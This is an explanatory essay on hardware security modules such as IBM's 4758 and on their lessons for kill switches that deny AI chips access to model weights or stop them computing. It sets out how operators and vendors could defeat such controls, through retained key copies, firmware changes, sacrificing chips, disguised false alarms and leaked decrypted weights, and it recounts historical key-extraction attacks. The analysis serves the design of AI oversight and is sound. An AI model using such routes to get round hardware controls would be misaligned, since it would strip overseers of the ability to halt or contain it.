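# Erasing keys on tampering: hardware security modules as a model for kill switches on AI chips, and where they fail against insiders

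## What a hardware security module does and what a kill switch on an AI chip would have to do

A hardware security module (HSM) is a sealed computer that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them in readable form. Banks use HSMs to protect customers' PINs, and other organisations use them to guard the keys that sign software and certificates. The better models contain sensors and erase their keys when the sensors detect a break-in.

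The same design could in principle provide a kill switch for an AI accelerator, a chip built to train or run AI models, such as a data-centre GPU. Models differ mostly in their weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output, and anyone who copies a model's weights can run it. If the weights reach the chip only in encrypted form, and the key is stored inside something like an HSM, destroying the key leaves the chip unable to decrypt them. But the banks were worried about thieves and dishonest employees. A kill switch on an AI chip may have to work against the company that runs the model or the company that made the chip, and both have far more access than a bank clerk.

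### The problem the banks had

To check the PIN that a customer types into a cash machine, a computer at the bank has to hold the key that protects the PINs, and anyone who reads that key can decrypt them. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson, 2020), a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, traces the hardware security module (HSM) to the 1970s, when Mikhail Atalla had the idea of a black-box module for managing PINs. Banks thought that commercial operating systems would probably never protect PINs well enough, particularly from the banks' own insiders, so they moved the keys into separate hardware. An administrator with full control of the bank's main computer could still send PINs to the module for checking, but was not supposed to be able to read the key.

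The first modules were metal cases containing a small computer and a memory chip that kept its contents only while it had power. The power line to the memory ran through switches on the lid, so opening the lid cut the power and erased the keys. Maintenance crews therefore erased the keys whenever they changed the batteries, and the bank's key custodians reloaded the keys afterwards. With this arrangement, Anderson writes, the owner "could hope" that the keys stayed under the control of its own trustworthy staff.

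The bank could erase its keys at the slightest sign of tampering because it had kept another copy to reload.

### Evidence, resistance and response

Tamper evidence makes an attempted break-in visible afterwards. The foil seal under the cap of a medicine bottle shows the buyer if someone has been inside, though it can't keep anyone out. Tamper resistance makes a break-in slow, costly or likely to destroy what the intruder wants. A bicycle lock, for example, only delays a thief who has the right tool. Tamper response is an automatic action triggered when sensors detect a break-in. Some clothes shops use ink-filled tags that burst when a thief forces them, ruining the garment.

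An HSM responds to tampering by erasing its keys, also called zeroization. The US standards agency NIST makes this the minimum response in *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2001), the second version of a standard better known as FIPS 140. A module that only raised an alarm would not qualify as tamper-responding.

Designers combine tamper evidence, resistance and response because evidence and resistance each have limits. Evidence helps only if somebody inspects the seal while there is still time to act, as when a bank finds a broken seal and replaces its keys before the thief uses them. After the Walker family sold US Navy key material to the Russians for more than twenty years, Anderson writes, engineers set out to "reduce the street value of key material to zero", either by making keys hard to extract or by making extraction obvious. An intruder with enough unsupervised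 time will get through any casing, but a hard one forces the intruder to cut or drill, which a sensor can detect, triggering the response.

Tamper response is prone to false alarms. Vibration and power surges can set off the sensors, but temperature causes the most trouble. An aircraft hold can get as cold as −40°C, so a module that erases itself when frozen may not survive delivery. Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. Making the sensors less sensitive saves some modules from false alarms but lets more break-ins go undetected. NIST also says that detection and response "are not substitutes for tamper evidence", presumably because sensors can fail and a seal might still record what they missed.

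Evidence of tampering with an AI chip would be much less useful if the suspect were the operator, the organisation that runs the model and usually has physical control of the chips. Someone from outside would have to inspect the seals in the operator's data centre often enough for the inspections to make a difference.

### Why erasing a short key is enough

Encryption uses a key *K* to turn a readable file *W* into a scrambled file *C*. Anyone who has both *C* and *K* can recover *W*. If the cipher is sound and the key was chosen at random, *C* is useless without *K*.

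Erasing a key is appealing because a key is far smaller than the data it protects. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Overwriting that much storage at five gigabytes a second takes nearly seven minutes, during which an intruder can cut the power. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, and a device can destroy it in a tiny fraction of a second. Guessing the key afterwards is hopeless, because there are 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, about 10⁷⁷, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. A device that uses many keys can encrypt them under one master key, store the results anywhere, and lose access to all of them by destroying the master key.

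All of this depends on a condition that is easy to state and hard to meet. No other copy of the key may exist, and no other copy of the readable file. Either one defeats the erasure completely:

- A backup of the key in a safe, or in a second module, restores access to the encrypted weights.
- A chip has to decrypt weights in order to compute with them, so readable weights are sitting in its working memory while the model runs. Erasing the key does nothing to those; the device has to wipe them too.
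- If somebody copied the readable weights last month, erasing the key today comes too late.

Banks deliberately break the first part of this condition. Their custodians keep the means to reload the keys so that the bank can get them back after a false alarm. For a kill switch, this is a serious problem, because whoever can restore the key can undo the kill switch. But if nobody can restore it, every false alarm permanently cuts a very expensive chip off from the weights. The designer must either choose someone to hold the power of recovery or accept those losses.

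### The FIPS 140 levels

FIPS 140 grades cryptographic modules in four levels. The 2001 version (FIPS 140-2) sets out the physical side as follows.

| Level | Physical protection | Erasure of readable keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | During maintenance, by hand or automatically |
| 2 | Adds tamper evidence: opaque coatings or enclosures, with seals or pick-resistant locks on covers | As at level 1 |
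| 3 | Adds a hard coating or strong enclosure, and vents shaped to prevent undetected probing | Automatic and immediate when someone opens a cover, door or maintenance access point |
| 4 | Adds a detection envelope around the whole module, and protection or testing against abnormal temperature and voltage | Immediate on penetration from any direction |

At levels 1 and 2 a person may do the erasing, which would make a kill switch useless against that person's employer. Level 3 devices monitor their doors, but only level 4 also covers an attacker who breaks through the wall of the enclosure. NIST describes level 4 as suitable for places with no physical protection. Anderson calls the gap between levels 3 and 4 huge and reports that experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack. IBM's engineers had originally proposed six levels, of which the standard adopted the first three and the sixth.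 Many of the better commercial products then aimed for an unofficial level between 3 and 4, which the industry called "3+".

At level 4, the highest level, the 2001 text requires a detection envelope only for modules made of several chips. A single-chip module instead needs a hard coating that will probably wreck the chip if anyone pries it off or dissolves it. A bare AI processor could therefore in theory reach level 4 without a sensing envelope, but a circuit board carrying a processor and separate memory chips would need one.

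NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), or FIPS 140-3, has replaced the 2001 text. It keeps the four levels but takes its detailed requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. NIST says the only major changes are new rules on non-invasive attacks, which don't involve opening the case (reading a key from variations in power consumption, for example), so the older wording is still a reasonable guide to the rest.

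NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list, and Ivezic (2026) reported the change that day in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*. The older modules still work, and NIST still supports buying and using them for existing systems, though new purchases should come from the active list. Replacements have been slow to arrive. In July 2026 FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, counted 285 modules in review under FIPS 140-3 and 234 in laboratory testing. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, reported 854 FIPS 140-3 validation records by December.

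A product can have a FIPS 140-3 certificate without being a tamper-proof box, so it is worth checking the certificate's level. For example, the register in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016, updated November 2026) includes an active certificate for the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library at level 1. The entry for physical security reads "N/A".

The bigger limitation here is that the standard relies on the operator. Both the 2001 and 2019 versions make whoever operates the module responsible for ensuring that it is secure enough for the owner of the information inside. Their examples of adversaries are hackers, criminals, activists and economic competitors, all outside the organisation. ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012) similarly warns that controls are only as effective as the administration of the policies around them. That is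 reasonable advice for a bank protecting its own keys. If the operator is the adversary, a level 4 certificate still has some value, because the envelope reacts to a drill regardless of who is holding it, but the adversary administers the policies around the module.

### Which attacker is an AI company?

In 1991, when IBM launched a module called the 4753, it published a classification of attackers that security engineers still use. Anderson gives the three classes:

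1. Clever outsiders are intelligent but may know little about the system and have only moderately sophisticated equipment. They tend to exploit an existing weakness.
2. Knowledgeable insiders have specialised training, understand parts of the system and can potentially get at most of it, often with very good tools.
3. Funded organisations can assemble teams of specialists, analyse a system in depth and design new attacks. They may recruit knowledgeable insiders.

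IBM designed the early 4753 to resist the second class of attacker and its successor, the 4758, to resist the third. Anderson considers the scheme a bit dated, because clever outsiders can now rent equipment that only funded organisations used to own, and university teams can do work that once took a national laboratory.

An AI chip's operator would be a funded organisation that already employs knowledgeable insiders. It would have the chips in its own building and could work on them without time pressure. It may also own thousands of identical chips, so its engineers could ruin a few while learning. This is close to the worst case IBM had in mind for the 4758, and arguably somewhat beyond it, because a bank's module normally sits in a room where an intruder has to avoid a guard.

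The vendor designs the chip, signs its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip's own controllers) and installs its first keys. It also has the resources of a funded organisation, but its main advantage as an attacker is its authority over the chip, which IBM's classes leave out because they rank attackers by skill, knowledge and money. The vendor does not need to drill through the envelope if it can sign new firmware that changes when the envelope triggers an erasure, or if it kept a copy of a key it installed at the factory, so adding more layers of mesh does not protect against it.

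### Two things called a kill switch

People use "kill switch" for two mechanisms that fail in different ways.

One kind of kill switch denies a chip access to a model's weights, though the chip can still run other models. The system might release the key to the weights only after attestation, a signed statement by the chip about which hardware and software it is running, and destroy the key if the chip's sensors detect tampering. Because this design protects a secret, experience with hardware security modules applies fairly directly, including the lesson that a single leak can permanently end the protection. If one copy of the weights leaks from any chip or backup, other chips can run the model.

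The other mechanism stops the chip from computing at all. The chip might require a licence, which is a signed, time-limited permission, and halt when it expires. An attacker then wants to keep the chip running, which need not involve learning any secret. Erasing keys helps only if the designers have made the chip unable to run without them. But a successful attack need not spread in the same way, because someone who physically alters one chip to ignore its licence has to repeat the work on the next, unless the attack exposes a flaw that every chip shares. Stopping a chip also does nothing about weights that have already been copied elsewhere.

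Tamper response is only one part of an HSM or a kill switch. An HSM erases its keys when someone attacks the box, but a kill switch would often be needed when no one has tampered with the hardware, such as after a court order or when a model behaves dangerously. It therefore needs a second trigger, either a command to stop or the absence of permission to continue, and tamper response protects that trigger from removal. The person or organisation that controls the trigger becomes another insider.

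### The insiders

An insider is anyone whose authorised role gives them access to the device, its keys, its software or its manufacture. Three such roles come from the history of bank modules and three more from AI chips.

| Insider | What the role allows | What erasing keys on tampering does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Key custodian | Keeps a key, or one component of it, and loads it into the device | Nothing, because the copy is outside the case |
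| Maintenance engineer | Opens and services the device | A lot, unless the engineer can disable the sensors first |
| Programmer | Writes or runs the software that sends the device commands | Nothing, because the case stays shut |
| Operator | Runs the model and usually has physical control of the chips | Deters opening the hardware, but not misuse of a working chip |
| Vendor | Designs the chip, signs its firmware and installs its first keys | Little, since the vendor can change the firmware or keep a key |
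| Authoriser | Holds the signing key for licences | Nothing, because a valid licence is not an attack |

The usual remedy for a dishonest custodian is to split the key into components and give them to different people, so that nobody can rebuild it alone. That works less well when one company fills several of these roles, because the same boss can give two custodians the same instruction. An AI company that operates its own chips also employs the programmers and perhaps the custodians, and a vendor might issue the licences for the chips it sells.

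## The IBM 4758 and its successors: how a module senses tampering and erases its keys

The threat from maintenance engineers shaped the hardware more than the threat from any other insider at a bank. An engineer had a good reason to open the box and understood what was inside it, which the guard standing by usually did not. An AI chip's operator would be in much the same position, but with no guard present.

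IBM's researchers worked on the problem for about fifteen years before the company began selling the 4758, a sealed computer on a plug-in circuit board, in August 1997. Its designers published an unusual amount about how it works, so we know fairly well which threat each part is meant to counter.

### From lid switches to a sensing membrane

An intruder could avoid the lid switches on an early module by cutting through the side of the case to reach the key memory. The second generation therefore added photocells, which detect light entering the case, and tilt switches, which detect movement. *Tamper Resistance* describes how an engineer could still disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next.

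By about 2000 the better products kept the parts that need servicing, such as batteries, apart from a core containing the sensors, processor, key memory and alarm circuits. Manufacturers potted this core, sealing it in a solid block of hard, opaque epoxy. An engineer could now change a battery without going near the keys, and anyone who wanted the keys would have to cut or drill, which the guard was meant to notice. Anderson thinks this is too much to expect of a guard on the minimum wage, and a patient engineer left alone for a while could get through the epoxy.

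The block therefore had to contain something that would break. In the mid-1980s IBM built a prototype called µABYSS, in which loops of nichrome wire, about as thick as a human hair, ran through the epoxy to a sensing circuit. Milling, etching or burning into the block should break the wire and cause the keys to be erased. But because wire and epoxy are such different materials, an attacker can slowly wear away the epoxy, leave the wires intact and then bypass them. In 2018 the hardware security researcher Sergei Skorobogatov exposed a live, battery-powered chip inside a Vasco Digipass 270, a small authentication device that also relied on wires in epoxy.

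IBM next made the conductors from nearly the same material as their surroundings. The 4753 had a membrane printed with conductive ink, surrounded by a tougher material of similar chemistry. The 4758's membrane was a urethane sheet containing four overlapping zigzag conducting patterns, also potted in a similar substance, so that anyone cutting into the block has trouble even finding the conductors.

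*Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1998) describes wrapping several layers of this material around the electronics like gift wrap. The only cable exits between the folds, because an ordinary connector would leave a hole in the wrapping. The alarm circuit monitors the conductors for breaks, short circuits and contact between layers. It also monitors how well the conductors carry current, so a bypass that merely closes the circuit may still set off the alarm.

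Each extra layer gives the attacker another task with a low chance of success, while the outer layers may still be live. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of four independent layers undetected. The chance of getting through all four is 1 in 10,000. A thief with one stolen module would almost certainly fail, but an operator willing to ruin 100,000 modules could expect about ten successes. In practice the odds would probably improve along the way, since an engineer who has mastered one layer has learned a good deal about the next.

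IBM limited the damage from a successful attack by giving each card its own secrets. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann, Perez and colleagues, 2001) lists among the design goals that compromising one device should not breach the security of another. This would be hard to achieve with a kill switch for model weights, because every chip's key would give access to the same weights.

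An attacker can work out the keys without opening the case, by measuring the card's power consumption or the faint radio signals it gives off. The 4758 has solid aluminium shielding and a filter on its power supply to suppress these signals. Anderson places the shielding inside the membrane, so that nobody can cut a slot in it to serve as an antenna, whereas Smith and Weingart describe a grounded shield around the whole package. The card may well have had both.

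Sealing a computer like this makes it hard to cool. Dyer and colleagues report that this limited how fast the 4758's components could run, even though its processor was only a 99 MHz 486. An AI accelerator gives off far more heat, so nobody can simply wrap one in the 4758's membrane.

### From alarm to erasure

IBM did not want the 4758's security to depend on anyone inspecting the card. Smith and Weingart point out that the user may be the attacker, and can hardly be trusted to report signs of tampering. The manufacturer has the skill to spot those signs but may not want the liability for missing them. Smith and Weingart also feared that an attacker could open a card, modify it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. IBM designed the 4758 to resist its own user, which makes it a more relevant model for a kill switch than a device that only has to resist outsiders.

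The sensors run all the time, drawing power from a small battery when the host computer is off or the card is in a warehouse. A chip that checks its sensors only when it is switched on is much weaker. In 1995 the chipmaker STM put a zigzag sensor line across the surface of its smartcard chips, but a smartcard has no battery, so the chip could detect a break and overwrite its keys only when it next had power. Anderson says an unpowered shield is straightforward to attack with the right laboratory equipment, which rents for about a hundred dollars an hour.

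When a sensor on the 4758 trips, a dedicated circuit starts the erasure without any software. Dyer and colleagues considered software too slow and unreliable for this, and a processor under attack might not keep working long enough to overwrite anything.

The keys are in static RAM, a type of memory that holds its contents only while it has power. The battery that runs the sensors also powers this memory, so an attacker who disables the sensors by cutting their power also erases the keys. Flash memory, the kind in a memory stick, keeps its contents without power, and erasing it takes energy that no device can guarantee having during an attack. The 4758 stores its programs and larger files in flash, so it encrypts anything secret there under a key in the battery-backed memory.

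To erase the keys, the circuit switches the static RAM's power connection to ground, which engineers call crowbarring. At the same time, it isolates the memory's data, address and control lines, because current leaking in through them could preserve the bits. The card also clears its working memory, and the circuit holds everything else in reset, so the processor cannot run.

Erasure leaves the owner with a circuit board that holds no secrets. The erased secrets include the private key that proved the card was a genuine, untampered 4758. Each card generates this key itself at the end of manufacture, using its own source of random numbers, and exports only the public half, so IBM has no copy to restore.

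In principle this also protects the owner against IBM, though the owner has to trust that the hardware and firmware are as advertised. Smith and Weingart suggest that a paranoid user could open several cards and inspect them. That would probably expose a vendor that had altered every card, but it could easily miss a few altered cards meant for a particular customer.

Erasing the keys doesn't necessarily stop the card from computing. Dyer and colleagues write that if somebody breaks in and replaces the card's programs, the damaged card might still run the same application. It could no longer authenticate itself or read its encrypted data. An AI chip built this way would lose access to the weights it protected, but someone willing to rework the board might get it running again with a different model.

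### Memory that keeps what it should lose

All of this depends on static RAM going blank when it loses power, but sometimes traces of the data remain. Engineers call this memory remanence.

One reason keys can survive a loss of power is burn-in. If a memory cell holds the same bit for years, its transistors age unevenly, and the cell tends to return to that value when power comes back. Anderson describes a security module that had used the same master keys for some years. When it was powered up, about 90% of the relevant bits took their old values.

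Losing most of a key's bits is nearly as bad as losing all of them. DES, the cipher that banks used for decades, has a 56-bit key, with about 7 × 10¹⁶ possibilities. If no more than six of those bits are wrong, only about 37 million candidates remain, few enough for a computer to test easily. The 4758's software counters burn-in by periodically inverting the stored data, so that each cell spends time in both states and ages more evenly.

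Cold makes static RAM hold its contents longer after the power is cut, because the charge that represents each bit leaks away more slowly. The data can last several seconds below about −20°C, and minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Smith and Weingart warn that at low temperatures it can survive even when the power connection is shorted to ground. An intruder who chilled the module first might therefore reach the memory before it was erased.

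The 4758 has a temperature sensor that erases the keys before the memory gets cold enough for them to survive erasure. It also has a radiation sensor, because ionising radiation can make static RAM retain its data and may disrupt the circuits around it. Both sensors can go off when nobody has touched the case, because the keys must be erased while erasure still works.

FIPS 140 allowed the manufacturer of a level 4 device to leave out this kind of protection and instead test the device exhaustively under abnormal conditions. In *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (1999), Smith, Perez and colleagues thought such testing would probably be impractical for anything with more than one complex component.

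Anderson writes that remanence seems to have got longer as components have shrunk, and that it varies unpredictably within a product line. A module might pass a remanence test with one make of memory chip and fail with the same make bought a year later, because the chip's manufacturer has no reason to care about remanence. Anyone producing tamper-responding AI hardware for years would have to keep testing new batches of memory chips.

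Dynamic RAM, the memory that computers use for working data, has the same weakness. It keeps its contents for several seconds after losing power, and for longer when cold. In 2008 Alex Halderman and colleagues showed that they could often recover encryption keys from it this way. The working memory of an AI accelerator is a form of dynamic RAM, so unencrypted weights held there may still be recoverable for a short time after the power is cut.

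### False alarms and cards that cannot come back

A cold flight can set off a module's temperature alarm just as an attacker's freezer can, and this may have disabled some of the modules that Anderson's group bought.

IBM made this problem harder by arming each card at the factory, because the card then had to stay within its temperature limits all the way to the customer. Smith and Weingart admit that this was a substantial drawback, but if IBM had armed the cards after delivery, somebody could have altered one in transit without leaving a trace.

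IBM shipped the 4764, which replaced the 4758 in 2005, in a thermally insulated box with gel packs. It warned that shipping the module below −15°C or above 60°C could activate the sensors and leave it permanently inoperable. The later 4769 could be shipped at temperatures down to −34°C, according to IBM, so an aircraft hold at −40°C would still be too cold. Its lower limit in storage was +1°C. If IBM packed the 4769 in the same kind of box, the insulation probably accounts for much of the difference between the shipping and storage limits.

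People can also set off the sensors by mistake. IBM says in instructions for an earlier card that removing the batteries incorrectly triggers the sensors, which erase everything in protected memory whether they go off "by tampering or by accident".

In a few cases, the designers avoided having to choose between false alarms and missed attacks. When the 4758 gets too hot to work reliably, it pauses, and it erases its keys only if the temperature goes above the storage limit. Low voltage also stops the processor without erasing the keys, while excessive voltage counts as tampering. But once the card detects something that looks like a break-in, it has to erase its keys before it's clear whether the attempt will succeed.

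False alarms matter more in a large fleet. If one module in a thousand erased itself by mistake each year, a bank with twenty modules would probably never see it happen. An operator with 100,000 AI chips would see it about twice a week.

IBM's designers worked out a way to restore an erased card, but a card that lost its keys in a cold lorry may look exactly like one that an attacker opened, modified and rebuilt. Smith and Weingart call this problem "basically unsolvable", because neither card has any secrets left to prove its history and a dedicated attacker can copy anything visible.

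Their compromise was to restore erased cards using a secret that survives erasure. An attacker could extract that secret by taking a card apart and then build a fake, so a restored card would have no certified key until a trusted authority initialised it again. The new certificate could warn everybody that the card had been restored. IBM's support team decided not to offer the service.

An authority that restored AI chips after false alarms would face the same difficulty. An operator that wanted to return altered chips to service could blame a batch of faulty sensors, and the authority would have little evidence beyond its own inspection.

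Thales' Luna modules, which compete with IBM's, are easier to return to use after an erasure. According to Thales' *HSM Zeroization*, a Luna keeps its stored keys encrypted and decrypts them into temporary memory only while using them. Erasure clears that memory and destroys the key needed to decrypt the stored ones. The module deletes the unreadable stored keys the next time it powers up, and the owner can then initialise it again.

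Several keys are exempt from erasure, including one that certifies that Thales built the hardware and another that allows remote recovery from a tamper event. Keeping them is convenient, but Smith and Weingart's objection applies to any secret that survives erasure. If an attacker extracts it, a counterfeit can use it to pass as genuine.

The events that trigger erasure on a Luna, which are also relevant to a kill switch, include a factory reset, too many failed logins by the security officer, certain policy changes and a return to older firmware. None of these requires an attack on the case, so a commercial module already offers erasure on command, though the owner's staff give the commands.

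The two companies' designs are otherwise fairly similar. The 4758 also kept encrypted data outside its battery-backed memory. According to IBM's security policy for a version of the current model, the 4770, the module relies mainly on encrypted data stores on the host computer (IBM, 2023).

### How the 4758 stood up to evaluators and attackers

The 4758 was the first device certified at level 4 of FIPS 140-1, the original version of the standard. Smith and colleagues write that hardware at that level had to resist any physical attack the evaluation laboratory attempted. The documentation came to nearly 1,000 pages. IBM also had to supply a formal mathematical proof that the card's internal software preserved its security rules.

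The hardest question about the casing was how big a hole an attacker could make without being detected. The standard required the module to detect any penetration, but no laboratory can test that, because a smaller drill is always possible. IBM, the testing laboratory and NIST eventually agreed on a specification based on the best drilling technology of the day, which has presumably improved since then.

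Smith and colleagues asked NIST to publish a fixed limit in the next version of the standard. They also proposed an intermediate level, between 3 and 4, for devices that could detect only holes 10 to 100 times bigger. Setting up a production line for the package was at least as complex as designing it, which suggests that similar protection for AI chips would be hard to produce quickly.

The card then became an attractive target, and from 2000 to 2005 Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking it. He writes, "We never figured out how to attack the hardware of the 4758." The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* likewise reports no known physical attack. The attacks that worked, including the key extraction in that paper's title, went through the card's software.

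This is a very good record. Anderson's group had broken many other devices, and some manufacturers had even supplied it with samples of their competitors' products. But the record covers only published attacks, and an intelligence agency that had found a way in would have kept quiet. Smith and Weingart wrote that no provably tamper-proof system exists, and that physical security will remain a race between defender and attacker. A chip in a data centre has to resist new attacks for its whole working life with the casing it left the factory in.

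Not every 4758 was certified at level 4. *Certificate 117* (2000), Cryptsoft's copy of a NIST entry, lists one variant, the 4758-023, at level 3 for physical security. Another NIST entry copied by Cryptsoft (2000) covers a 4758 with an added layer of operating software. Its physical security stayed at level 4, but its overall rating was level 3 because a module's overall rating is the lowest of its individual ratings.

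IBM's later generations have kept the same approach. Anderson wrote in 2020 that the 4765 was not hugely different from the 4758, apart from fixes for some of the bugs his group had found. The 4765 reached level 4 in February 2011, according to Cryptsoft (2011). NIST's *Certificate #3164* (2018) gave the 4767 the same rating, and its *Certificate #4079* gave that rating to the 4769. NIST has since moved both certificates to its historical list.

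The current model is the 4770, which IBM's *How to Order* describes as the latest and fastest in the family. IBM sells it for its own mainframes and Power systems and for some ordinary servers. The batteries now sit on a separate board. IBM lists no maintenance role among the module's authorised users, so maintenance engineers, who caused so much trouble with early modules, are not authorised to work inside it.

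NIST's *Certificate #4558* rated a version of the 4770 at level 4 in August 2023. It expired on 21 September 2026, when NIST retired the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates. On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed two versions under review for FIPS 140-3. Until one of them passes, IBM's best module appears to have no active certificate. The more pressing problem is again in the software. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on CVE-2025-13375, a flaw with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, warns that someone who has not logged in could run commands with elevated privileges.

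## How security modules lost keys to people with authorised access

Nobody has publicly broken through the 4758's casing, but people have found many other ways to get keys out of security modules. Most of these use access that someone already has through their job and would not trigger a tamper sensor.

### Custodians who gave away the whole key

The simplest way to steal a key is to copy it before it goes into the module. *Tamper Resistance* describes some early modules that read their master key from a memory chip plugged into a socket, and others that needed someone to type it in as a string of numbers. A custodian could take the chip home and read it, or copy the numbers onto paper.

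Banks responded by splitting each master key into two or three components, which different departments kept in different safes. The module typically combined the components with exclusive-or, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. With two components, if one custodian's component has a 0 in some position, the key has the same bit there as the other component, which the custodian can't see. If the components are random, a custodian who holds only one of them learns nothing about the key's bits.

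Splitting the key between custodians protects it only while they keep their components apart. They were supposed to enter the components themselves after each repair, but managers often gave both to the engineer to save themselves the trouble. Anderson blames senior men who thought using a keyboard was women's work, and doubts that anyone read the manual.

In one case, a dishonest engineer who was authorised to repair the module and connect equipment to it got the managers to enter the components of its master key through a laptop. The laptop acted as the module's terminal and logged what they typed, which gave the engineer the master key. Anyone with that key and encrypted copies of the module's other keys could then decrypt those too. The module had received the right components in the usual way, so its sensors had nothing to detect.

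A good loading procedure makes this harder. *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Bond and Anderson, 2001) recommends one that banks used with some copies of the Visa Security Module, a 1980s device for protecting PINs sent between banks. Three officials stood around the machine while a special key put it into a highly privileged state. The machine printed three components of a new key, each with the same check value, and the officials took them to the other bank. The new key became active there only if the combined components matched the check value. The original Visa module had its own terminal and printer, so there was no obvious need for a visitor's laptop.

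The 4758's greater flexibility weakened shared control. Staff managed its keys through the ordinary computer it was plugged into. A bank could divide a key among three or more people, but the card's banking software distinguished only between the person who entered the first component and those who entered later ones. Two dishonest custodians could therefore load a key they had chosen, however many custodians the bank had appointed.

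Bond and Anderson also found that a single custodian could alter a key component to help an attacker misuse the resulting key. IBM suggested testing each key when it arrived. Bond and Anderson replied that if everyone who uses a key has to test it, any one user can conspire with any one custodian. Three custodians and twenty users make sixty such pairs, and adding people adds more pairs.

### Engineers who came back

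A maintenance engineer could disable a module's sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next, with a legitimate reason to open the case both times. Anderson presents this as the threat designers had to deal with but gives no example of a bank that lost keys this way, so the evidence is weaker than for the laptop.

Hardware designers protected keys from maintenance engineers more successfully than banks protected them from custodians. The designers moved the serviceable parts outside the sealed core, so ordinary repairs no longer involved touching the sensors, and a sensor could safely treat any cut into the core as an attack.

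The sensors improved over the same period, but this change worked mainly by limiting what engineers were allowed to do. Applying the same limits to AI hardware would be harder if the parts that need regular repair, such as memory and cooling, had to sit inside the protected enclosure.

### Programmers who sent valid commands

The programmers who write and run a bank's software can send commands to the bank's security module, for example to check a PIN or encrypt a key for another bank. Visa wanted no single employee of any bank in its network to be able to learn a customer's PIN.

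Bond and Anderson showed that the modules often failed to protect keys and PINs from people with authorised access. A programmer with permitted access to the bank's computer could send valid commands in an order the designers had not expected and get a result they had meant to prevent. With the Visa module, the programmer could work out any customer's PIN. The 4758's banking software, the Common Cryptographic Architecture, could also be made to leak PINs or keys. In an experiment on a module made by Prism, whose products were widely used for prepaid electricity, Bond and Anderson extracted the master key.

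Designers missed these weaknesses partly because the 4758's banking software had about 150 commands. These can form about 22,500 sequences of two commands and more than three million of three, too many to check by hand even before considering the data sent with each command. Bond and Anderson found one of the flaws in the Visa module by inspection and another by writing a program that traced how the commands could transform keys and data.

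Most of these findings came from research rather than actual thefts. Bond and Anderson mention one real incident, in which a programmer was able to extract PIN keys after a key shared between banks was compromised. The flaws were also expensive to remove because the banks' modules had to keep working with one another. In 2001, perhaps 20,000 banks ran more than 600,000 cash machines, supplied by over a dozen manufacturers.

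IBM fixed some of the bugs, but the command set kept growing. Visa sometimes required new operations to support a new payment feature, and Anderson says these could introduce weaknesses into every bank's modules at once. Adida, Bond and colleagues (2005), in *A Note on EMV Secure Messaging in the IBM 4758 CCA*, found that two recently added commands on the 4758 again exposed secret keys and PINs.

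A smaller command set gives designers less to check, but it does not guarantee security. The Prism module had only about 25 commands as standard, and it was the one that leaked its master key in the experiment.

Some manufacturers now provide two sets of commands, an internal one that they try to keep clean and an external one that follows the customer's industry standards. The software between them has to anticipate and block any harmful combination of commands. Specialist firms also sell firewalls that filter what reaches the module. According to Anderson, many banks buy expensive modules to comply with the rules and then rely on other access controls to protect the modules from attack. This partly returns them to the arrangement the modules were supposed to replace.

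An AI chip's operator would have the same sort of access as a bank's programmer, because its engineers have to load models, send inputs, collect outputs and update software. A designer could probably give an AI chip fewer security commands than a bank module has, but would still have to make sure that no combination of them released the weights or a usable key.

### Flaws in the module's own software

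Programmers at a bank can exploit only what the module's software permits, but sometimes it permits too much. Mike Bond, Daniel Cvrček and Steven Murdoch examined the software in the key token of the Luna CA3, a security module made by Chrysalis-ITS. They found code that accepted a new verification key without checking who had supplied it. Someone could then use that key to authorise the export of live keys from the module.

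The manufacturer's programmers had the authority to decide what counted as permission to export a key, and the module carried out their decision. *Tamper Resistance* does not explain why the code was there. It could have been a forgotten maintenance feature, a programming mistake or a deliberate back door, and the sensors would not have detected any of them.

In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a different type of flaw in the SafeNet ProtectServer, a module sold by Gemalto. It was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than it has reserved space for and overwrites whatever comes next. They confirmed it on a real module and used it to install their own firmware, which stayed in place and could copy out all the module's secrets. An attacker would have to send data to the module, which the operator's programmers can normally do.

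Fixing a flaw like this takes new firmware, so an AI chip's vendor could not simply give up its power to change the firmware.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof and offers more protection than ordinary testing. IBM supplied such a proof for the 4758's internal software, and Anderson's group found no comparable way to take that software over. But the proof did not cover the banking software that most customers ran on top of it, and the keys leaked through that banking software. Extending the proof to cover it would have helped only if someone had first written the right rules, including rules about combinations of commands.

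Designers can also limit how much damage an authorised user can do. Bond and Anderson describe shops that sell codes for prepaid electricity meters from a vending machine with a security module inside. The module counts how much electricity the shop has sold and stops sales at a credit limit until the distributor reloads it with an encrypted message. A dishonest shopkeeper can cheat the distributor only up to that limit. A similar limit would work less well for model weights, because a single leak may do all the damage. The meter scheme is closer to the idea of a chip that stops when its licence runs out.

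### Sharing control of the internet's root key

If no individual can be trusted with a key, the obvious answer is to require several people to approve its use. The key at the top of the internet's naming system is one of the best-documented examples of this.

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A security extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers. A computer that checks them follows a chain of keys back to one private key, the root key signing key. Someone who could use this key freely could sign false keys further down the chain.

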